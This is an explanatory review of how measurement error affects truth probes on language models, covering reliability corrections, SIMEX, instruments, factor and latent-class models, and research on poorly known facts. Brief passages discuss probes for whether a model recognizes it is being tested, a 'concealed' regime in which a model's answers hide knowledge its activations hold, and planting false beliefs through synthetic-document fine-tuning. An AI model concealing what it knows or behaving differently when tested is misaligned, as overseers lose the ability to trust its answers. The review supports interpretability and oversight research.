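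Multiplying every lie detector score by the same positive constant doesn't change the order of the scores, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. To improve the detector, researchers have to reduce the noise, for instance by averaging over paraphrases. They may also need to refit the slope for poorly known facts, since the best predictive slope is flatter where readings are noisier.

### Correcting a slope

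Regression calibration, described in *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026), replaces each noisy reading with the expected true value given that reading, then fits the regression as usual. If probe scores average 0 and have a reliability of 0.6, a score of 2 becomes 1.2. Multiplying every score by 0.6 makes the slope 1/0.6 times as steep. The researcher needs to know the reliability, and the noise must be unrelated to the outcome. According to *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026), the method is consistent for linear models but only approximate for others, such as logistic regression.

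*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) tested the simplest errors-in-variables correction, which divides the slope by the reliability, on simulated data with a true effect of 1.0. The predictor was the quality of a language model as each user experienced it, estimated from the user's past mix of tasks. The uncorrected effect was 0.876, with a confidence interval from 0.788 to 0.955, which excluded the true value. Users' task mixes in different periods correlated at 0.861, and dividing by this estimate of reliability gave 1.017, with an interval from 0.915 to 1.109. The correction was only approximate because the outcome was binary, and Tribbia warns that it may overcorrect in more strongly non-linear cases.

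SIMEX, short for simulation-extrapolation, makes the problem worse in order to measure it. Researchers add artificial noise to the readings in steps, record how the slope shrinks, and extend the curve back to the point where no noise would remain. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the original noise has half the variance of the belief:

| Variance of added noise, relative to the original noise | Slope |
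|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| −1 (no noise left) | 1.00 |

It is impossible to add a negative amount of noise, so the last row has to be extrapolated along a curve. The right curve gives 1.00, but a quadratic through the first three rows gives 0.90 and a straight line through the first two gives 0.83. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) stresses that SIMEX needs a known error variance and the right curve, and that researchers have rarely applied it to several noisy variables at once.

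*What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) applied SIMEX to several characteristics, such as clarity and relevance, that GPT-5.4 had rated in 16,940 interview responses. The aim was to test whether clarity failed to predict a response's value only because the ratings were noisy. After SIMEX, clarity's coefficient was still close to zero. The coefficient for relevance to the research question, the strongest predictor, rose from 0.922 to 1.320, but the coefficients for relevance to the interviewer's immediate question and for spontaneity fell, from 0.081 to 0.040 and from 0.093 to 0.002 respectively.

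When one predictor is measured with noise, a regression can attribute part of its effect to a correlated predictor, which lowers the first predictor's coefficient. *Scalar-on-function regression with measurement error in the functional regressors* (2026) notes that in multiple regression the result can depend on correlations between the predictors and between their errors. For probes, this matters most with plausibility. Suppose only belief affects a model's answers, with a slope of 1, and belief correlates with plausibility at 0.6. If the researcher measures plausibility exactly and belief with a reliability of 0.5, the regression gives belief a slope of 0.39 and plausibility 0.37. A reader would conclude that the two matter about equally, although plausibility has no effect.

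SIMEX cannot remove errors that the predictors share with the outcome, and Ivey and colleagues' data probably contain some. GPT-5.4 rated both the outcome and most of the predictors. Ivey and colleagues examined 40 large disagreements between the model and human raters. In 10 of them, the response was short and the model had rated it lower than people did on most characteristics.

A method labelled "errors-in-variables" does not necessarily correct for attenuation. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) applied an "errors-in-variables bootstrap" to a rank correlation across 14 models. The correlation fell from 0.860 to 0.842, whereas removing attenuation would have raised it.

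### One reading as an instrument for another

A second reading can correct the slope without any estimate of the noise variance:

slope = covariance of the outcome with reading 2 ÷ covariance of reading 1 with reading 2

If the errors in the two readings are independent of each other and of the outcome, they add nothing to either covariance. Statisticians then call reading 2 an instrument for reading 1. The two readings could come from two probes trained on different statements, each scoring a different paraphrase of the same claim.

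Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, used this method on ratings by two Anthropic models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 18,796 job tasks by how much generative AI could help with them, and Claude Sonnet 4 re-rated a fifth of them. Regressing wages on the Haiku ratings gave a slope of 0.080, or 0.100 with the Sonnet ratings as an instrument. The differences between the two sets of ratings gave an estimated attenuation factor of 0.88, which would imply a corrected slope of 0.091. Espinal Maya regards the results as consistent.

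The agreement is weaker than it looks. The two slopes imply a factor of 0.80. The raters' scores for occupations had a correlation of 0.73, and at that correlation the formula used to get 0.88 gives at most 0.77. The workers in the wage regression may be concentrated in occupations on which the raters agree more, but the figures aren't enough to tell.

The choice of instrument matters even more. On 114 tasks that GPT-4o-mini also rated, Haiku and Sonnet correlated at 0.77, but GPT-4o-mini correlated at only 0.41 with Haiku and 0.31 with Sonnet. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. That is doubtful, because close relatives may agree partly by making the same mistakes. The method treats shared errors as signal, so the corrected slope remains too small:

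estimated slope = true slope × signal variance ÷ (signal variance + covariance of the errors)

Two probes that read the same activations are even closer relatives than Haiku and Sonnet.

### Three readings of one belief

If no reading is the belief itself, researchers can treat the belief as a hidden variable and infer it from what the readings have in common. The simplest version is a factor model with three readings, each standardized to a variance of 1:

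reading = loading × belief + error

A loading is the correlation between a reading and the belief. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two readings is the product of their loadings, so the three correlations among three readings determine their loadings.

Take a truth probe's score, the output margin, and the share of sampled answers that agree with the statement. Suppose the probe correlates with the margin at 0.5 and with the samples at 0.4, and the margin correlates with the samples at 0.6. Then:

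probe loading² = 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.33

The probe's loading is √0.33 = 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.87 for the margin and 0.69 for the samples.

A factor model can separate the belief from other stable content that a probe picks up, which replicates of one probe can't do. If this probe's reliability across paraphrases is 0.80, then 80% of the variance in its scores is stable, but only 33% comes from the belief. The other 47% is stable variance from content that the other two readings don't pick up.

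But the margin and the samples both depend on how the model answers questions, so they may share a bias. Suppose a tendency to agree with certain kinds of statement raised the correlation between them from 0.45 to 0.6. The probe's loading should then be √(0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.45) = 0.67, and the estimate based on 0.6 makes the probe look worse than it is. The bias can't be detected from these three correlations, because three loadings can fit them perfectly whether or not it is present. A fourth reading would give six correlations for four loadings, which would allow some checks.

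Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result. For Espinal Maya's three raters, it gives Haiku a loading of √(0.77 × 0.41 ÷ 0.31) = 1.01, but the loading is a correlation and can't exceed 1. Errors that Haiku and Sonnet share could cause this, or it could be chance in a sample of 114 tasks.

Sampling error is a particular problem on poorly known facts. If all three correlations are 0.10, the probe's loading is 0.32. With 400 statements, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05. If the margin–samples correlation came out one standard error too low, the estimated loading would be 0.45. If it came out two standard errors too low, it would be zero, and the formula would divide by zero.

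Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a similar statistical model using outputs instead of activation probes. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and collected 16 outputs per case, including stated probabilities and decisions such as whether to accept a bet. They then inferred one hidden belief per case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outputs correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where 50% is chance. Adding a second hidden dimension didn't detectably improve the predictions.

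This is good evidence that one number can summarize much of what a capable model does in uncertain cases. It is weaker evidence about obscure facts, which the study didn't cover, and the fit was much worse for less capable models. The hidden variable also captures whatever the readings share, so if plausibility affects the probe, the output margin and the sampled answers, the variable will mix belief with plausibility.

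### Beliefs as categories

Latent-class models treat the belief as a category, such as "accepts" or "rejects", instead of a degree. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979 for cases where doctors disagree about a patient. It estimates how common each category is and how often each rater confuses one category with another, assuming that the raters' errors are independent given the true category. Three yes-or-no readings have eight possible patterns, and because the patterns' proportions sum to one, seven of them are free. There are also seven unknowns: the share of statements the model accepts and two error rates for each reading.

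Swapping "accepts" and "rejects" throughout would fit the data equally well, so researchers need a rule to choose between the two solutions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to AI judges, chooses the one that agrees with the majority vote.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two readings are enough if there are two groups with different shares of positive cases and the same error rates. The two groups supply six free proportions, as many as there are unknowns (two shares and four error rates). Well-known and poorly known facts would not suit this method as the two groups, because the probe's error rates probably differ between them, and that difference is what the researcher wants to measure. A better design uses two sets of statements about poorly known facts, one mostly true and the other mostly false. The model must still lean toward the truth often enough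 that the share of statements it accepts differs between the sets.

Egami and Shin relax the assumption of independence by allowing readings to share a source of error, such as the difficulty of a text, if the researcher observes and adjusts for it. But adding a poor reading can make their estimates less precise. In their formula, a reading that is right 60% of the time in both categories contributes about 43 times as much variance as one that is right 90% of the time. Many readings may be poor when the model knows little about the facts.

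### The objection from shared errors

All readings of a model's belief come from one network, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven models to judge whether answers matched a reference, with ten samples per item. On the balanced part of the benchmark, the ten samples provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When a standard latent-class model was used to estimate the rate at which a model accepted wrong answers, its 95% interval missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings. Adding one parameter for the correlation between samples raised coverage on the balanced part to 90%, though estimating that parameter generally takes at least five samples per item.

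These numbers overstate the problem for measuring beliefs. Zhang and Martinez wanted to recover the truth, so they counted a mistake that a model repeats ten times as a shared error. But the repeated mistake may be an accurate reading of what the model believes. A prompt that makes the model say "yes" to almost anything would cause the same correlation, though, and we can't use repeated samples to tell the two cases apart.

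Readings from other models wouldn't solve the problem, because those models have their own beliefs. Their errors also aren't independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models together were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and on 5.1% of the items all nine were wrong.

A probe and a model's answers sometimes make different errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe indicated an error on 65% of wrong solutions while the model stated high confidence. This partly answers the objection, but the readings may measure different things. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe for detecting errors and a probe for whether the model knows an answer had almost perpendicular weights (cosine 0.007), so a single factor may not describe both.

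### Partial replies

One option is to report how much shared errors would change the estimate. In the three-reading example, a shared error of 0.15 between the margin and the samples would raise the probe's loading from 0.58 to 0.67. The same amount would lower it to 0.48 if shared between the probe and the margin, and to 0.46 if shared between the probe and the samples. A researcher who thinks any one pair could share this much error should report a range from 0.46 to 0.67.

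Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without any limit on shared errors, the readings reveal nothing about how common the hidden category is. They get useful bounds from outside evidence on accuracy. In one dataset, GPT-4 marked 56.2% of responses as toxic. Expert labels showed that it caught 79.5% of the toxic responses and cleared 87.1% of the others. If those rates are minimums, the toxic share must lie between:

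(0.562 + 0.871 − 1) ÷ 0.871 = 0.497 and 0.562 ÷ 0.795 = 0.707

The true share was 0.65. Chen and colleagues extend the method to regression slopes. For beliefs, no expert can supply the labels, so researchers would have to measure accuracy on facts where they are confident of what the model believes. Accuracy may be lower on poorly known facts.

Using a different paraphrase or prompt for each reading removes some shared errors, as it does when correcting a single correlation. But the choice of context also affects which belief the researcher measures. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities stated for that case depended on which reasoning text came before the answer. Readings that follow different texts capture what the model's answers have in common across contexts, but miss any belief it formed while reasoning.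 Varying the context also can't remove a bias present in every context, such as a general tendency to agree.

Researchers could also invent facts, randomly choose which ones to include in further training, and use that choice as an instrument. The random choice is unrelated to a fact's wording or plausibility, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that instruments are robust to measurement error. If the training raises the average probe score by 0.5 and the share of answers that affirm the fact by 20 percentage points, the estimated slope is 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 percentage points per unit of score, and the noise in individual scores averages out.

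This works only if training affects the answers solely by changing the belief. If repetition also teaches the model to complete a familiar phrase, the slope will be too high. Exposure can't simply replace belief labels, because how often a model saw a fact doesn't establish whether the model believes it. If a few repetitions hardly change the average probe score, the slope will be very imprecise, so the method is hardest to use on barely learned facts, which matter most here.

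## What distinguishes a weak truth signal from a noisy one?

Low reliability can mean that the noise is large or that the signal is small. Reliability is a ratio of variances, so it can't show which. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the example of a reaction-time test in which 30 milliseconds of noise is a lot if people differ by 5 milliseconds but not much if they differ by 200. Krajcsi calls the amount of noise "absolute reliability" and the ratio "relative reliability", and warns that researchers often confuse the two.

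Correlations, corrected correlations and AUROC are all relative measures, so researchers have to measure the signal and the noise separately, in the same units, to tell a weak truth signal from a noisy one.

### Three ways to score 0.64

Suppose a truth probe scores true statements 2 points higher than false ones, on average, when the facts are well known. The readout noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores contain no other stable content. Then:

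AUROC = Φ(gap ÷ (√2 × standard deviation of the noise))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. On well-known facts the AUROC is Φ(2 ÷ 1.41) = 0.92. On poorly known facts, the same probe has an AUROC of only 0.64. Each of these states would produce that score:

- **Weak signal.** The gap has fallen to 0.51, and the noise is still 1.
- **Noisy signal.** The gap is still 2, but the noise has risen to 3.92.
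- **Label mismatch.** Statements the model believes still score 2 points above those it disbelieves, and the noise is still 1, but only 67% of the model's beliefs are correct.

| | Gap between truth labels | Spread across replicates | Spread within a truth label | AUROC | Reliability | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
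| Weak signal | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Noisy signal | 2.00 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Label mismatch | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The weak signal and the noisy signal have the same AUROC, reliability and corrected correlation because they differ only in scale. If we multiply every score in the weak case by 3.92, the gap becomes 2 and the noise becomes 3.92, the same values as in the noisy case. Any statistic that ignores the scale of the scores will therefore be the same for both.

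The corrected correlation of 1.00 means that the scores would separate true from false perfectly if there were no noise. This would be true even if the gap were only 0.01, so a correlation of 1.00 doesn't mean that the model has a truth signal of normal size.

Other stable content can distinguish a weak signal from a noisy one, as in the earlier table of four causes. But researchers rarely know how much of it there is, and the amount may differ between famous and obscure facts.

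The gap between the mean probe scores and the spread within each group distinguish a weak signal from a noisy one, because both are in the probe's own units. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) explains why for comparisons between groups of people. Random error widens the spread within each group but doesn't bias the raw difference between the group means, so only the standardized difference shrinks. This holds if group membership doesn't depend on a noisy measurement. Truth labels from a database meet that condition, but belief labels based on a few sampled answers are themselves noisy, and wrong ones shrink the raw gap as well.

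One reading each of 100 true and 100 false statements is enough to distinguish a weak signal from a noisy one. The gap between the mean readings for true and false statements is 0.51 for the weak signal, with a standard error of 0.14, and 2 for the noisy one, with a standard error of 0.55. The same sample is too small to distinguish the weak signal from label mismatch, which has a gap of 0.68. But label mismatch can be identified by its spread, because it mixes believed and disbelieved statements under the same truth label, which makes readings vary more within a label than across replicates.

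Vision researchers isolate noise in a similar way. In *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, participants saw identical stimuli twice, so any difference between a participant's two responses had to come from internal noise. With a probe, paraphrases take the place of repeated stimuli.

### A ratio offered as evidence

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a probe that reads a single direction in the activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.938 on 45 pairs of statements about common facts and 0.792 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts.

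Vicidomini also divided the distance between the average true and average false activations by the spread around those averages. The ratio was 0.55 on CounterFact, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Vicidomini concludes that this overlap "is not measurement noise" and attributes it to superposition, meaning that the model stores the truth of unfamiliar facts across many directions that also represent other features.

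That conclusion may be right, but the ratio can't support it. A small distance with ordinary spread and an ordinary distance with large spread both give a low ratio. Vicidomini also fitted the direction separately on each dataset, so even the raw distances would not be on a common scale.

Another of the paper's results counts against superposition as the main cause. If the signal had merely spread over many directions, a probe that reads all of them should have declined much less than the single direction did. A full linear probe fell by 0.135, from 0.989 to 0.854, while the single direction fell by 0.146. The full probe may have missed a scattered signal because it had to fit 1,536 weights to at most 250 pairs. Still, its results give little evidence that other directions held much truth information. Label mismatch could also explain part of the drop, because a model that knows few of the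 facts probably has some of them wrong.

### Why averaging doesn't settle the matter

It is tempting to average the scores over many paraphrases and see whether the AUROC recovers. If it does, the problem was apparently noise. But averaging improves the weak signal and the noisy signal by exactly the same amount:

| Readings averaged | Weak signal | Noisy signal | Label mismatch | Stable interference |
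|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

In the last column, the gap is 2 and the readout noise is 1, but the scores also contain other stable content with a standard deviation of 3.79. Averaging over paraphrases barely helps because that content is the same in each one. Li and Ni built a synthetic example in which all readings from one run share the same interference. The error in their estimate was 0.44 with readings from the same run and 0.0007 with independent readings.

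So if averaging recovers the signal, that is evidence against label mismatch and stable interference, but the signal could still have been either weak or noisy. This may not matter to someone who only wants a better detector, since averaging works in both cases. It matters a great deal for a claim about the model, because a weak signal means the model barely distinguishes true from false here, while a noisy one means it distinguishes them as well as ever but our readings are erratic.

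Averaging can also reveal label mismatch. Two normal distributions whose centers are two standard deviations apart merge into a single peak, so the mismatches in our example would look like one cluster before averaging. Averaging 16 paraphrases would reduce the noise to 0.25, and the scores under each truth label would then clearly form two groups. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that dividing each class of answers into two or three clusters made a detector slightly worse, and concludes that correct answers form one cluster and incorrect answers another. This finding does not show that few labels contradict the model's beliefs, since noise could hide the mismatches.

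Averaging reduces noise only if it is done over whatever causes the noise. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes that detect whether a model recognizes that someone is testing it. With one prompt wording and one sample of test items, the reliability of comparisons between models was 0.018. Noël estimated that unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt wordings would raise it to 0.541. A truth probe could have the same problem if researchers test it on thousands of statements in a single template.

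### Uncertain facts leave little to detect

Reliability also falls when the things being measured become more alike, even if the noise stays the same. For example, Krajcsi notes that a test can be less reliable among university students than among everyone their age, because students differ less from one another. Statisticians call this "range restriction".

The Stroop effect shows how misleading low reliability can be. People take longer to name the ink color of the word "red" when it is printed in blue. According to *The reliability paradox*, this effect replicated in every attempt in one large project that ran the same experiment in many laboratories. Yet when researchers test the same people twice, the size of each person's effect is often not very consistent. Nearly everyone shows the effect, so there is little stable difference between people to measure.

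Uncertainty about the facts narrows the range of the model's beliefs in the same way. Suppose a probe's score rises by 2 points as the probability the model assigns to a statement goes from 0 to 1. On well-known facts, the model assigns true statements a probability near 1 and false ones a probability near 0, so the gap between their average scores is about 2. On poorly known facts, it assigns true statements an average probability of 0.63 and false ones 0.37. The gap is then 2 × (0.63 − 0.37) = 0.52, almost the same as in the weak case. Here the probe still measures the model's beliefs accurately, but the gap is small because those beliefs are weak.

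Now suppose the model assigns a probability of 95% to the true statements and 5% to the false ones, and the gap is again about 0.5. A probe that worked as before would show a gap of 1.8, so this one detects only 28% of the difference in belief. A better probe would fix this, but no probe can detect beliefs that the model doesn't have.

To tell a weak truth signal from a noisy one, researchers need to know how much the probe's score changes per unit of the model's belief. They can estimate this slope by regressing probe scores on the model's stated probabilities. They also need to correct for noise in those probabilities, which would otherwise make a good probe seem less responsive to belief than it is.

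Range restriction may explain a result in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026). The researchers planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. The AUROC was above 0.98 on all five model variants. But among the problems with a planted error, the same scores were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. The paper points out that this can happen if the score saturates whenever an error is present. The score would then hardly vary among those problems, so it couldn't separate the ones with wrong final answers from the rest.

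### When the model always says yes

A model's answers can also be useless even when its activations contain a strong signal and the readings are not especially noisy. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, whether conclusions followed from lists of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and half contained a single change that made them invalid, such as an added "not". The model answered "yes" to all of them, so its accuracy was 50%.

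The researchers then trained a linear probe on 29 kinds of logical argument and tested it on a 30th, repeating this for all 30. The probe's AUROC was 0.964. The output margin, which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information had reached the model's output.

A model restricted to answering "yes" or "no" says "yes" whenever its margin is above zero. Here every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model said "yes" every time. But the margins were mostly higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Villuri and colleagues therefore moved the threshold from zero to about 2.93, a value they chose using the other kinds of argument, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

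Putting four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. It moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 81%, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed broadly similar. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and answer order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93).

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes in which a model's answers carry no information:

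| Regime | AUROC of the output margin | AUROC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing they tested for |

Qwen3-0.6B is mainly miscalibrated, but it also shows a little concealment, since the probe still beats the margin by 0.076. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the difference was only 0.008. Researchers who compare a probe only with the model's answers could therefore mistake a badly placed threshold for hidden knowledge.

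Part of the probe's success came from plausibility rather than logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because a negated sentence often sounds less likely. They therefore built a second task in which plausibility could not help. An ant moves around a grid, and the model must judge whether a given final position is correct. Each wrong position is the correct endpoint of another path, so a probe given only the position did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500.

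On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Villuri and colleagues classify the long paths as "absent" and the short ones as partly computed. This makes sense because a small model can probably track two moves but not six. The "absent" classification also shows that their method doesn't find hidden knowledge in every case.

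"Undetected", the word in the paper's summary, describes an AUROC of 0.581 more accurately than "absent", which is too strong. If all the variation within each class were independent readout noise, averaging scores over 16 rewordings would raise the AUROC to 0.79.

### Failures that a reliability correction can confuse

Villuri and colleagues' regimes don't separate a weak signal from a noisy one, because both would produce low margin and probe scores and count as absent. A reliability correction would add to the confusion, because it could return a high corrected correlation for a very weak but stable signal. A researcher might then conclude that the model knows the answer and the probe is just noisy.

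The correction can also make a miscalibrated model look noisy if researchers apply it to yes-or-no answers. Suppose the margin has an AUROC of 0.89, as in the study, and all variation within each class is readout noise. With the threshold in the middle, the answers are 80% accurate and have a reliability of 0.37. If the threshold is moved until only 5% of the answers are "no", accuracy drops to 55% and reliability to 0.05, although the noise in the margin hasn't changed. Researchers who divided by the square root of the reliability would mistake the threshold's effect for noise. When the model always answers "yes", the answers don't vary, so neither a correlation nor a reliability can be calculated.

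Moving the threshold doesn't change the margin's correlations, because it adds the same constant to every score. But only a probe can distinguish knowledge the model is concealing from knowledge it lacks. In both cases the margin can be highly reliable but unrelated to the truth, which leaves its corrected correlation near zero.

Label mismatch can also cause confusion when the task involves facts instead of logic. If half of a model's firm beliefs about obscure facts are wrong, Villuri and colleagues' method would detect no signal, even if the margin and the probe both track those beliefs perfectly.

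A margin that ranks answers backward differs from all of these cases. When a 4-billion-parameter model had to reply with arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no", the margin's AUROC fell as low as 0.03, apparently because the model had attached the letters to the wrong answers. Noise and weak signals can't produce an AUROC that low, and moving the threshold can't fix it.

### A design that would separate the causes

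An experiment to separate these causes would need one frozen probe, belief labels, several paraphrases of each statement, and facts whose training exposure the researchers control. It could work as follows:

1. Invent a large set of facts and randomly decide how often each one appears in the training text of a single model.
2. After training, ask the model neutral yes-or-no questions about each fact to find out what it believes.
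3. Train a probe on well-known facts, then freeze its weights, layer and scaling.
4. Score every invented statement in several paraphrases that differ from the wordings used in steps 1 and 2.
5. Compare the gaps and spreads at each level of exposure.

As exposure falls, each cause should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Gap between truth labels | Gap between belief labels | Spread across paraphrases | Stable spread within a belief label |
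|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | Falls | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Readout noise | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged |
| Label mismatch | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Other stable content | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises |

The probe has to stay frozen because retraining can change what it measures. When Noël built two probe directions from the same prompt wordings but different items, their cosine similarity was 0.9995, where 1 means identical. With different wordings, it was 0.37. A gap of 2 along one of those less similar directions wouldn't be comparable to a gap of 0.5 along the other. Standardizing the scores separately for each group of facts would also remove the difference in spread that separates a weak signal from a noisy one. To check that the results don't depend on the choice of probe, researchers can repeat the comparison with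 several frozen probes.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) shows that the first two steps are feasible. The paper argues that it is nearly impossible to estimate how often a real fact appears in a model's training data, even with access to all of it. The researchers therefore invented 150 facts, such as a cure called "Hoibalbali" for a made-up disease, and trained eight models on ten paraphrases of each. The models consistently learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. Open-ended questions would therefore classify some facts as unknown when the model already accepts them, so the design uses yes-or-no questions for the belief labels.

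Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced a fact's answer in the training text, the models gave the new answer to open questions but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Researchers should therefore ask about each statement separately instead of assuming that a model which believes one answer must reject the others.

To study label mismatch, researchers could also train the model on false claims about real subjects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then applied truth probes trained on general knowledge. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes mostly classified the planted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. Their outputs therefore mostly matched the model's apparent beliefs, which the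 fine-tuning was designed to make differ from the truth labels.

However, synthetic training can leave detectable traces. Slocum and colleagues could train other probes to distinguish most of the planted falsehoods from true statements, though not the most plausible ones. They suspect that the probes partly relied on the style of the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. Planting true facts in the same way provides a control, since a probe that responds to the style should classify those as false too.

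Training on false text can reverse a model's preference for the correct answer. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained models on mixtures of true and false versions of 52 facts, then measured how strongly the later layers favored the correct answer. The average preference was between +3 and +4 when 10% of the texts were false, about −1.5 at 50%, −4.5 at 90% and −7.3 at 100%. But preferences for individual facts tended to flip abruptly during training, and their standard deviation across questions was roughly 3 to 6. An average near zero could therefore come from firm beliefs in both directions, which would be visible only in the scores for individual facts.

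Churina and colleagues trained a separate model for each mixture. Randomizing exposure within one model is safer for comparing gaps, because training can change the scale of the activations. However, facts taught in brief additional training may not resemble facts that appeared twice in the model's original training. Researchers can avoid this problem in small models by controlling the training from the start. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) did this with synthetic facts and varied the share of true sentences. A linear separation between true and false appeared even when 99.9% of the sentences were true, but it took longer to emerge as that share rose. A weak signal in such a model may therefore still be forming, so researchers should repeat the measurements at several points in training.

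## What have experiments on poorly known facts found?

Researchers have tested truth probes on facts that a model partly knows, on invented places and drugs, on questions whose answers appear in the prompt, and on correct answers that a model never gives. None of these studies measures how much readout noise, label mismatch and weak signal each contribute to the fall in accuracy. Most change several things at once, but some of their results are evidence for or against a particular cause.

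### Half-known facts

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, and their average accuracy with LLaMA2-7b was within 0.2 percentage points of the original 83%.

They then made the false statements harder. Azaria and Mitchell had replaced part of each true sentence at random, which produced absurdities such as a zebra that flies. Servedio and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. They kept a true statement only if its perplexity was among the lowest tenth of all the candidate sentences for that fact. They paired it with a false statement whose perplexity was at most 10% higher, and often lower. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on the original statements, for LLaMA2-7b at its best layer:

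| Topic | Original test statements | Plausible test statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Inventions | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Companies | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Animals | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Elements | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Training on the new statements raised the average from 0.74 to 0.77. Poor knowledge probably doesn't explain the fall from 0.83, because the filter favors facts to which the model assigns high probability. It is more likely that the original probes relied partly on plausibility. They must also have used something else, because they still classified about three quarters of the new statements correctly, even though the model often assigned higher probability to the false ones than to the true ones.

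The result for elements counts somewhat against Azaria and Mitchell's conjecture that the models knew that topic poorly. If they were right, keeping only the likelier facts should have raised the score, and it didn't. But the more plausible falsehoods would also have lowered the score, and perplexity is a rough guide to knowledge. Servedio and colleagues cite evidence that models often assign similar perplexity to sentences they have seen and sentences they haven't.

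They next tested probes on half-known facts. They asked each model each trivia question ten times, had GPT-4o mini grade the answers, and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. They trained and tested probes on these answers, holding out one trivia website at a time. Average accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7b, depending on the layer, and about the same for OPT-6.7b. Choosing a better threshold didn't help, so this is a different problem from the misplaced threshold that Villuri and colleagues found.

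How bad an accuracy of 0.59 is depends on how the model's wrong answers are distributed. If a model gives the correct answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half, it has no preference between them, so even a perfect reading of its beliefs would do no better than chance. If it instead spreads the other half evenly over five wrong answers, it gives the correct answer five times as often as any of the others, and a perfect reading would separate right from wrong completely. An accuracy of 0.59 would be surprisingly good in the first case and very poor in the second. The ten sampled answers already show which pattern each question follows, so this would be easy to check.

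We also can't tell how much of the error was readout noise, because the probes were applied to only one wording of each answer. Poor knowledge may not explain the whole drop from 0.83 to 0.59, since the material also changed from short template sentences to free-form answers.

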